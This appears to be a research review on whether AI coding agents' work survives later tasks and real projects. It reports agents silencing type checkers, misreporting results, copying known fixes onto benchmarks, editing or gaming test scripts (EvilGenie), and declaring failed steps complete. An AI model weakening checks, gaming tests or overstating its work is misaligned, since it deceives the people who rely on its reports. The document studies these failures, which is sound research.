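The judge also looked for agents that weakened or bypassed a check on their work, like the agent that silenced the type checker. This happened in 14.7% of *SWE-chat* sessions and 0.7% of internal ones. Almost half of the severe cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's detailed review rules gave agents more rules to break.

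A third is a high rate, but it covers a wide range of faults. The judge's instructions keep honest mistakes out of the severe category, so the milder cases may include agents that misreported a test result because they misread it. The large difference between the two collections is also a reason not to treat either rate as typical. The users and tasks differed, and Claude Opus 4.6 alone accounted for nearly four fifths of the *SWE-chat* sessions that the judge checked for overselling. The Redwood Research essay's author likewise expected to see more of these problems than most users do, because of a habit of giving agents very large, hard-to-check tasks.

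In another respect, the study probably undercounts the problem. The researchers chose not to measure laziness because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something. They also could not always see the full code, so they often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. An agent that did half the job and described it vaguely could escape notice. The figures therefore measure how often agents misreport their work, but not how often the work later failed.

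### Cheating that lasts

Work can fail after it has been scored whether or not the agent cheated to get that score. The compiler made of stored answers involved cheating and is useless on any new program. The database with disconnected features is also fragile, but it involved no deliberate cheating.

An agent can also cheat and still deliver work that lasts. Jain had a language model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from bugs that developers have already fixed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. Usually it found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. Sometimes it found the fix in the project's history, which the benchmark included by accident.

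Using the maintainers' own fix is cheating if the score is meant to measure problem-solving. But because the maintainers wrote, reviewed and adopted that fix, it may well be the most durable repair available for the software's users, and a programmer who met the same bug at work would be right to look for it. Jain accepts that a test can legitimately allow such access, and objects only when it changes what the score means.

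When Jain removed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus had retrieved the fix in roughly 55% of its attempts (63% of 87.1%), yet it lost only 14 points without access. Apparently, it could have fixed most of those bugs unaided or by remembering the fixes from training, but looked up the answer because that was easier.

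A check a month later would catch the disconnected database once somebody combined two features in a query. It would still pass the copied fix, as long as the maintainers' repair still worked. Blocking access to known answers would stop the copying but would not help with the disconnected database.

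## Does code that passes today make the next task harder?

The nine pasted copies in the expense program cause no trouble until somebody asks for another change. To measure this delayed effect, researchers have to keep assigning and grading work on the same code. In several benchmarks published in 2026 that do this, agents do worse as their own code piles up, but much of the decline comes from tests that the code already failed when the agent handed it in. It is less clear whether code that passes its tests also makes later work harder, because the two experiments that address this most directly have conflicting results.

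### Agents that build on their own code

*SlopCodeBench*, which Orlanski and colleagues first published in March 2026 and later revised, divides 36 programming problems into 196 checkpoints. An agent writes the first version of a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but no memory of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to work with it at later checkpoints. The agent never sees the tests.

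GPT 5.5, the best of the 15 models in the paper, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints under strict scoring, which requires the code to pass the new tests and every test from earlier checkpoints. No model completed a whole problem. Newer models have done little better, with GPT-6 Astra listed at 16.33% on a leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*.

Under strict scoring, one broken feature at the second checkpoint fails every later checkpoint until the agent repairs it. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when Orlanski and colleagues ignored the tests from earlier checkpoints, and 66.8% when they counted only the tests of behaviour that the specification explicitly states or shows. Even this most lenient score, averaged across all models, fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the programs grew over the course of a problem, while the average cost per checkpoint more than doubled.

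*Multi-step SWE*, from November 2026, uses much larger steps. Each of its 69 chains has 5 to 15 steps. Each step is a request, such as upgrading an interpreter for the Lua language from version 5.3 to 5.4, with a time budget of two to four hours. An attempt solves a chain only if it passes every step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but solved the chain in only 18.5% of its attempts. Thirty-eight of the chains were not solved by any model.

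Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Bad code may make the next step harder, but there are other possible causes of this gap. Most of the graders retest earlier behaviour, so an unrepaired fault is usually enough to fail the next step. Failures also cluster in the weaker models and the harder chains.

Later steps may also be harder in themselves. In one chain, agents implement successive versions of the program that executes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Of the 36 attempts, 13 to 16 passed each of the first seven steps, but only 3 to 6 passed each of the last three, which introduced new cryptographic operations. The decline might come from accumulated mistakes or the cryptography. Runs that start each step from a correct reference solution would separate these two causes, and *Multi-step SWE* lists them as future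 work. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) already uses two settings to isolate the effect of accumulated errors. Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates in that benchmark fall from 80% to 38%.

### Does tangled code cause the failures?

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. They start from cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure that counts the independent paths through a function, so that every added branch raises it. Multiplying a function's complexity by the square root of its length in lines gives what they call its mass. Structural erosion is then

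erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Erosion is the share of the program's complexity found in functions that are already hard to follow. It rose in 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5%.

One run ended up with code much like the nine pasted copies. At first, Opus 4.7's program, forge, read command-line options with Python's standard parser. By the eighth checkpoint, Opus 4.7 had replaced the parser with a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options. The main function had grown from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity from 13 to 92.

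Human projects erode too, but less. Average erosion across 473 open-source Python projects was 0.34, compared with 0.68 in the agents' code. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects for which the researchers could measure a trend. However, the timescales aren't closely comparable, because a checkpoint adds a set of features to a small new program, while the sampled human changes may be days or years apart in a project of any size.

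*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' code with developers' code on problems the agents had solved. Code from 15 of the 20 models followed conventions such as naming rules and line lengths better than the developers' code did. But all 20 models scored worse than the developers on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity.

The code got more tangled and the agents got less successful, but this doesn't establish that tangled code makes the next task fail. In *SlopCodeBench*, erosion, the measure of tangle, explains little of the failure. Its correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was close to zero (−0.018), and its correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was weak (0.167). Program length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for the cost. A long program takes more reading whether or not it is well written.

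Prompting agents to write better code made their code cleaner at the start but did little to slow its decline. One prompt warned agents against a list of bad habits, including oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless error checks. It cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model's strict pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Another prompt, which told agents to plan before coding, improved tidiness less and lowered the strict pass rate slightly more. Under both prompts, the code generally kept deteriorating across checkpoints at about the same pace as without them. The exception was GPT 5.4, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last when it was given the list of bad habits.

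### The same task on two versions of the code

Having an agent attempt the same task on two versions of the code helps separate the difficulty of the task from the effect of the starting code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with a method called CodeThread. They began with 1,377 tasks from existing benchmarks, each a fix or a new feature for a real project. They deleted the bodies of certain functions in the project and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests of existing behaviour and still failed the tests for the original task. The agent's functions and the developers' functions were therefore equally good by the available tests. An agent then attempted the original task on each version.

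The researchers ran four models on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, agents resolved fewer tasks when they started from agent code. The largest drop was on SWE-bench Pro, where GLM 4.7's success rate fell 13.1 points, from about 45% to 32%. GPT-5 did slightly better on agent code in two of the four benchmarks. Across the four models and the 406 tasks they had in common, the average loss was about 5.5 points. It was largest for refactoring tasks, which reorganise existing code, at 8.2 points, and smallest for bug fixes, at 4.1.

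The agent succeeded on only one of the two versions in 454 cases, and in 64.3% of those it was the developers' version. The researchers ran each case only once per version, so any one of these differences could be luck, but luck alone would rarely produce a split this uneven.

Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that predicted which version would lead to success. Four standard measures of the rewritten functions' complexity and length did not, but changes in how the functions checked their inputs or handled errors did. When the agent's version contained such a change, the odds that only the developers' version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

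Such changes are easy to miss. In a C program that manages a cluster of servers, the developers' function returned zero to signal failure to the calling code. The agent's function searched the error message for certain words and, if it found them, printed the message and carried on. In a web interface written in TypeScript, the agent disabled an option that had been clickable, so a dialog box never opened and all nine tests of the next task failed. Orlanski describes a similar weakness in *SlopCodeBench* runs by Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The models differed mainly in places such as validation and reporting, and once a wrong assumption entered there at the third or fourth checkpoint, every later checkpoint built on it.

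But these changes account for only a minority of the failures. Patel and colleagues used a language model to examine 262 cases in which the agent's functions behaved differently from the developers' and only the developers' version led to success. The model traced the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%). In 74.4%, the failure had some other cause, which the researchers have not identified.

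### When the inherited code already fails

Pan, Zhang and colleagues published a related experiment, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, in October 2026. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three changes each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agent makes the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own earlier work. The researchers first checked that the developers' patches, applied in order, keep passing the tests for earlier changes, except a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. If one of the remaining tests fails in the agent's version, the agent's code is at fault.

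Across 1,996 pairs of results from five coding systems, each with two models, agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The rate was lower for all ten combinations of system and model, and the average loss grew from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later losses.

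When Pan and colleagues also required every earlier test to pass, the loss grew to 14.0 points. They then split the results by whether the code that the agent inherited from itself passed the tests for earlier changes:

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
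| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passes earlier tests, next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

Part of the loss in the second row comes from the scoring, which counts an inherited test failure against the next task until the agent repairs it. Agents rarely repaired these failures, and because the tests were hidden, they often couldn't tell that anything was wrong. But the inherited faults also interfered with new work. Even on the tests for the new task alone, agents did 7.6 points worse when they started from their own failing code.

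In the project python_unidiff, for example, an agent had to add a function that reads a block of text, and its function dropped the line endings when splitting the text into lines. The function failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the program accept text. The agent found its earlier function, copied its way of splitting lines, and failed again. The same agent solved this second task when it started from the developers' code.

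There was no measurable disadvantage when the inherited code had passed the earlier tests. The 95% confidence interval around the +2.7-point difference runs from −0.5 to +6.1, and Pan and colleagues conclude that this excludes a disadvantage larger than half a point. That is true of the combined score, which covers the new task and all earlier tests, but on the new task alone, the difference for the same events was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage remains possible. The agents didn't have to work noticeably harder either. On tasks they solved both ways, they used only about 3% more text, measured in tokens, when they started from their own code.

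### A patch that passed twice and then broke

Individual patches can still cause trouble after passing. An agent had to make parse_crontab, one of the 50 projects, work under Python 3. The project interprets the schedules of recurring jobs, and it used `xrange`, a function that Python 3 no longer has. The developers defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the calls inside the function that the task exercised. Both solutions passed the tests for this change and for the next one.

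Later commits to the project added more code that used `xrange`. When the agent had to make the program accept "sun" as the end of a range of weekdays, it succeeded on the developers' version. On its own version, 8 of the 10 tests failed because code unrelated to weekdays used `xrange`, which was not defined there.

The agent's patch is a clear case of fragile completion, since it worked until the surrounding code changed. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair because the developers wrote the new code for their own version of the file, in which `xrange` was available. A programmer working on the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name as soon as the new code ran. Replaying a project's real history gives the developers' design this advantage whenever later code was written to fit it.

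An agent's earlier work sometimes makes the next task easier. In the 619 events in the table's last row, agents succeeded only when starting from their own code in 53 cases and only when starting from the developers' code in 36. They were more likely to succeed from their own code when their earlier change had already touched functions that the next task needed.

### Why the two experiments disagree

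When agents built on agent-written code that had passed its tests, Patel and colleagues found an average loss of about 5.5 points, while Pan and colleagues found none. A loss of 5.5 points lies outside both confidence intervals that Pan and colleagues report for passing code, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The most plausible difference is what the agents had to get right the first time. In CodeThread, an agent recreates functions that the rest of the project already relies on, working from a description written by a language model. If neither the description nor the tests cover how the original function handled bad input, the agent has to guess, and a later test may depend on that guess. In SWE-Maintain, the agent makes a new and usually small change. The developers' version typically alters 17 lines in one file, so there is less existing behaviour to disturb. The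 inherited code also has to pass hidden tests written or selected specifically for that change.

Task difficulty may matter too. Only about a third of the events in SWE-Maintain started from agent code that passed the earlier tests, and these were probably the easier ones. When agents started from the developers' code instead, they succeeded in 54.3% of these events, compared with 23.7% of the rest. The median project was also small, at 1,744 lines. CodeThread's losses were largest on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks required edits to about eleven functions on average. Passing code may therefore be a good foundation for small, easy changes but a worse one for large changes.

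The two experiments also used different models. Patel and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, while Pan and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.6-Luna and a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Newer models may alter existing behaviour less often, but the experiments cannot confirm this because they have no model in common.

Neither experiment found that the complexity or size of the first change predicted failure at the next task, which fits the weak correlations in *SlopCodeBench*. Pan and colleagues had only 36 such failures, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the best predictors in both studies concern what the code does: whether it passes the earlier tests, and how it handles inputs and errors that those tests may not cover. Adding tests of error handling to the first step of CodeThread would help settle the disagreement between the two experiments.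 If the loss were smaller for agent code that passed the added tests, incomplete testing would explain at least part of it.

### Failures that were there from the start

Most of the inherited test failures in SWE-Maintain began with a first change that failed its own hidden tests when the agent submitted it, rather than with working code that later changes broke, as a falling success rate might suggest. An inherited test failure at the second change means, by definition, that the first change failed those tests, which happened in about 57% of the sequences. Agents almost never fixed these failures, so nearly all of these sequences also began the third change with failing tests. By a rough count from the published rates, these sequences account for about four fifths of the 1,349 failing starting points. Some of the remainder come from second changes that failed their own tests. In 28% of all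 the failing cases, the agent had produced no valid change at the preceding step.

These are missing cases, like the date ranges in the expense program or the combined queries in *SpecBench*. A grader that ran the hidden tests at the deadline would have found them without waiting for a second task. The changed error handling in CodeThread was also already in the code when it passed, but finding it would have required tests that nobody had yet included. In *Multi-step SWE*, attempts also failed early. In the first fifth of a chain, on average, only 34.9% of them had passed every step so far.

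Some code works at first and breaks later. Chen and colleagues measured this with 100 tasks from 68 real projects. In each task, agents had up to 20 rounds to develop the code towards a version that the project's developers had reached an average of 233 days later. The researchers counted regressions, where a change makes a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions completely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, did so in more than half.

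When a new change breaks working code, the fault may lie with the change rather than the code. Claude Code with GPT-5.6-Luna solved 55.0% of the later tasks in SWE-Maintain when it started from the developers' code, but only 41.0% without breaking something that had worked. Every earlier test passed at the start of those runs. Counting such failures against the earlier work would penalise developers, or agents, for somebody else's mistake. That would be justified only if their design had made the mistake easy to make.

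### What the experiments leave open about incentives

None of these experiments varied the agents' incentives. The researchers tested models that were already trained and did not update them based on their scores. In *SlopCodeBench* and SWE-Maintain, the agent started every task in a fresh session with only the current request and the existing code, so it had no information about which requests would follow. An agent with an incentive to prepare for later requests might therefore have written the same code as an agent without one. Most chains in *Multi-step SWE* include an instruction to keep a handoff note, which suggests that more work is coming, but the benchmark has no comparison group without the note.

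Comparing agents with developers doesn't isolate the effect of the incentive either. Developers often expect to maintain their own code, which gives them a reason to make it last. But they also tend to know the project better and have a clearer idea of where it is heading, and either advantage could make their code easier to build on, even without a difference in incentives.

How agents ended their failed steps in *Multi-step SWE* provides some indirect evidence. Only 12% of the failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. In 52%, the agent declared the step complete and mentioned no shortcoming. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The agents that stopped despite a known fault may have learned that further effort isn't worthwhile, or they may have tried to fix the fault and given up.

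Many of the agents that declared success may have believed it. They tended to stop once the public tests or their own tests passed, and an agent that misreads a specification will usually write tests that repeat the misreading. In one attempt to build a web page layout engine, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the sizes of floating elements wrong. Only two public tests covered these elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. In successful attempts at the same steps, agents more often checked their work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program.

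In *SlopCodeBench*, agents wrote less tangled code when the prompt asked for it, so lack of skill can't be the only reason for the tangle. But asking for less tangled code is different from rewarding it, and the prompt named several of the faults that the researchers were measuring.

Chen and colleagues come closer to a score that rewards durable work. If a(c_i) is the agent's progress after round i, their score is

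e = Σ_i γ^i · a(c_i) / Σ_i γ^i

When γ is 1, every round counts equally, and a larger γ gives later rounds more weight. As γ increased, models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose in the ranking, while models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that the companies' training methods explain the difference. However, they changed the weights after the agents had finished, so no agent could respond to them. Testing the incentive itself would require training two copies of one model on the same chains, then comparing their code on new chains. One copy would be rewarded only for each step as it is handed in, and the other would also be rewarded for how later steps turn out.

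## What happens to agent-written code after it is accepted in real projects?

In an open-source project, a programmer or an agent proposes a change as a pull request, a set of edits with a description. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main version. This decision is a deadline check with a person as the grader. The project's public history shows whether later commits (saved edits) extend, fix or undo the merged code.

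On the whole, projects have not changed or undone merged agent code sooner than merged human code, though they seem to have fixed bugs in agent code somewhat more often. People chose which tasks to give to agents, so the differences may reflect the tasks as much as the code.

### A merge decision as a forecast

A reviewer who rejects the nine pasted copies in the expense program is predicting the extra work they will cause later, which can't be predicted from a test of the program's output.

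In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, compared with 1.3 hours for a typical task done from scratch. The 26-minute figure directly estimates the work left after a solution passes the tests, but it rests on four solutions and the judgement of people who don't maintain the projects.

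For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing which patches were written by humans. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

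Some of these patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests could have caught those faults at once. Only the rejections for code quality are forecasts of later problems. These forecasts are noisy, since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. They are also hard to verify, because a rejected patch never enters the project and nobody learns what problems it would have caused. In the experiments where agents inherited code, complexity barely predicted whether the next task would fail. Reviewers may therefore overrate tidiness, or they may be right about difficulties for human readers that those experiments didn't measure.

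METR gave each agent one attempt, whereas developers usually revise their work after feedback, so real projects might eventually accept many of the rejected patches. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a newer benchmark in which more than 20 maintainers helped define what they would refuse to merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a solution that fails any of these blocking criteria scores zero. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that even the most capable models struggled. Like METR's study, the benchmark relies on maintainers' judgment of code before it is merged and doesn't measure how much work the code causes later.

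### Reversals and repairs

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027 in projects that also received agents' pull requests. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file it changed most and searched that file's commits over the next 90 days for messages that suggested a reversal.

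| Author of the pull request | Median lines changed | Reversal within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| Human | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human rate, in opposite directions. Kraishan concludes that which agent wrote the code matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote it.

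The low figure for Codex is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers 17,756 pull requests, but the projects with human pull requests contain only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. So at least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests come from projects with no human comparison, and those projects may undo changes less often. The measure can also count the reversal of someone else's change to the same file, and it misses code that a developer rewrites.

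Kraishan's other measure of maintenance divides the number of later commits to the file by the size of the original change. Claude Code did best, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its pull requests were nearly ten times as long, which alone could produce a gap of about that size. The difference in the raw number of later commits was negligible.

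Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, linked each repair to the change it repaired. For each pull request, they looked for later ones that were labelled as fixes, arrived within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether each later pull request corrected the specific change in the earlier one. The language model was right in 90% of the sampled cases where it reported such a fix.

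Over the same period, 3.68% of merged agent pull requests needed a fix (74 of 2,012), compared with 2.34% of human ones (95 of 4,063). Within the same projects, agent pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The relative difference is substantial, but the absolute difference is only about 1.3 more pull requests needing a fix per hundred merged. The agents were again from the first half of 2025, and they may have received different tasks from the human developers.

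Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. This suggests that many of the faults were already in the code when it was merged, like the date ranges in the expense program, and that ordinary use soon exposed them. A temporary workaround that lasted two months would not appear in the data.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared four features that reviewers could see at the merge and found almost the same distributions whether or not a fix followed. Within a given project, however, pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a fix. The researchers also cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests receive no recorded human review, so many may not have had a reviewer at all.

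### How long the lines last

Another way to measure durability is to follow each line of code until somebody changes or deletes it. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) did this for 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects. The agents' pull requests date from before August 2025, and the researchers followed the lines until the end of that year.

The reported hazard ratios compare how likely agent-written and human-written lines of code are to change at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means agent lines last longer. The ratio was 0.76 for Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which typically work under a developer's supervision. It was 0.95 for Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous engineer, and the difference from human code was not statistically significant.

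These figures weight every pull request equally. When lines were weighted equally instead, neither difference was significant, because a few huge pull requests dominated the result. One pull request contained 41.6% of Devin's lines.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions with different measures. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes a study by Popescu and colleagues in which, over periods of up to three weeks, human commits kept all their added lines more often than any tested agent's commits did. A commit fails that measure if even one added line changes, so the measure may penalise longer commits.

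Rahman and colleagues analysed their data in 88 ways to find out how much such choices matter. For the supervised agents, the choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, the result depended on whether the analysis treated every line as independent. When it did, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's lines changing sooner. When the researchers allowed for the fact that a single commit often changes many lines at once, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

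Code survival is a poor measure of durable work, even if it is measured perfectly. The hard-coded 2026 in the expense program would stay unchanged until somebody noticed the fault in January, and code that nobody uses can stay unchanged indefinitely. Developers may also change a line only because users wanted another feature.

The labels "agent" and "human" are also imprecise. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 agent pull requests for *Will It Survive?* and found that the agent had made all the substantive changes in only 67%. People may also have used AI help on the "human" code without leaving a trace. Both kinds of mixing would tend to hide a real difference between agent and human code.

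### Who fixes what, and how often

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) covers the newest agents in this research, across 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent and human lines changed at similar overall rates (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), but the reasons differed. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the agent lines and 2.7% of the human lines.

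That result depends on correctly separating bug fixes from other changes. When Rahman and colleagues applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, they also found no significant overall difference, but the excess of corrective changes depended on how they classified the commits. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels. A search for "auth", for example, also matches the "Co-authored-by" line that some agents add to their commits. Xia and Miller used rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Their labels closely matched one author's labels on a sample of 100 commits.

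Sawada and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, with bug fixes making up a smaller share of later changes in files created by agents than in files created by people. But they tracked changes to whole files, so a later fix might concern code that somebody else had added. The fixes verified by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues are better evidence on this point because each one corrects a specific earlier change. They support the view that agent code needed more repairs, at least among the agents of early 2025.

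Xia and Miller also tested whether six project features were associated with a heavier maintenance burden from agent code. The clearest association was with merging without review. For each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged unreviewed, its agent-written lines changed about 6% faster relative to its human-written lines. This fits the idea that weaker checks let more problems through, but projects that skip review probably differ in other ways, and the six features together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

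The evidence is less clear on who does the repair work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to their own work, while Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83% of the later commits to agent-created files. Both can be true, because the first figure covers only fixes within 30 days and the second covers all kinds of later work. Even when an agent writes the fix, a person may have had to notice the fault, ask for the repair and review it.

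Public code histories don't show how often merged code causes an outage. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large companies, 81% of whom linked an incident or outage in the previous six months to AI coding tools. The leaders estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026).

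This evidence is weak, partly because of its sponsor. A large company that uses AI for much of its code will probably have at least one such incident in six months, even if that code is unusually reliable. The reported figures also don't include a rate for human-written code or debugging hours from before the tools were in use.

### Slower projects but no slower successors

Accepted agent-written code may also slow work across a whole project. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt Cursor and compared how the two groups changed over the same months. The comparison isolates Cursor's effect only if both groups would have changed in the same way without it.

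In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Automatic warnings about possible faults rose by about 30% and a measure of code complexity by about 42%, and both increases persisted. The researchers also estimate that projects slow down as warnings and complexity accumulate.

Much of the increase came from having more code. Once He and colleagues accounted for the size of the project, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. Complexity doesn't fully explain the lost speed either, since they estimate that complexity would have had to increase roughly threefold to cancel the gain. They suspect that many developers grew frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

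The projects that adopted Cursor were mostly small and young, with a median of three contributors and a median age of about 17 months. The researchers controlled for age, but could not see how heavily each project used Cursor or whether its developers adopted it just as they were about to build something large. The data end in August 2025, and many projects adopted Cursor before its agent mode became the default in February 2025.

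*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial, found no such slowdown. In late 2024, 76 participants, most of them professional developers, added a feature to a small web application, and about half used AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 new developers, who had to extend the feature without AI and without knowing who had written it.

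The new developers took a median of 136 minutes when they started from AI-assisted code and 173 minutes when they started from code written without AI. The difference was not significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so a slowdown of around a fifth remains possible. The quality of the extended code didn't differ significantly either, on a metric from CodeScene, the lead author's employer.

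Only the new developers were randomly assigned to their groups. Among the developers who wrote the original code, Borg and colleagues gave AI to those who said they preferred working with it, so the two sets of code may also differ because different kinds of programmer wrote them. Most of the assistants predate autonomous agents, and a developer stayed closely involved in the work.

The results of the two studies are compatible if much of the harm comes from the amount of code. In the study by He and colleagues, projects were free to grow, and that growth accounted for most of the extra warnings. Borg and colleagues asked everyone for the same feature, which limited how much code an assistant could add. Even so, four of the 39 AI-assisted participants added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. The two longest submissions also scored highest on CodeScene's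 metric, which averages quality across files, so having more files doesn't in itself lower a program's score.

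## Could a stricter check at the deadline replace a later one?

Much of the work that fails after a deadline was already faulty when the agent submitted it, as in SWE-Maintain. A more thorough inspection at the deadline might therefore make a later check unnecessary. Pan and colleagues recommend a simple version, in which agents make sure earlier tests still pass as part of every change.

An immediate inspection would also keep the advantages of a deadline, which are quick scores for training and less reason for the agent to interfere with later events. If the inspection were good enough, a later check would be wasted effort.

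### Hidden tests and a second reader

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared two ways of catching an agent that games its tests: running tests it never saw, and having a language model read its code. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with the test cases and the test script, which the agents could edit. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Language model judges classified each solution as a legitimate attempt, a reward hack or a heuristic (a partial method that gets many inputs right). A person then reviewed the suspicious solutions.

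The judges did well, and the held-out tests added little. On problems with unambiguous answers, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. The held-out tests made both kinds of mistake. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both sets of tests. Such a solution might search properly on small inputs but always answer 0 on large ones, because 0 is usually right.

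The comparison rests on only 12 confirmed cases of gaming. The reviewers also checked few of the solutions that no method had flagged, so they may have counted some well-hidden hacks as honest.

These results seem to conflict with *SpecBench*, where held-out tests revealed enormous gaps, but the two studies used different kinds of hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same pool as the visible tests, while Zhao and colleagues wrote theirs to combine features that the visible tests cover separately. In the expense program, hidden tests with a few more single dates would expose the list of stored answers, but the date reader that fails on "5 Mar to 9 Mar" would still pass. A hidden test with a date range would catch both.

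Also, the judges were looking for cheating, and a judge doing that should clear the database with disconnected features, even though it doesn't work properly. A firm that wants durable work needs to know both whether the agent was honest and whether the software works.

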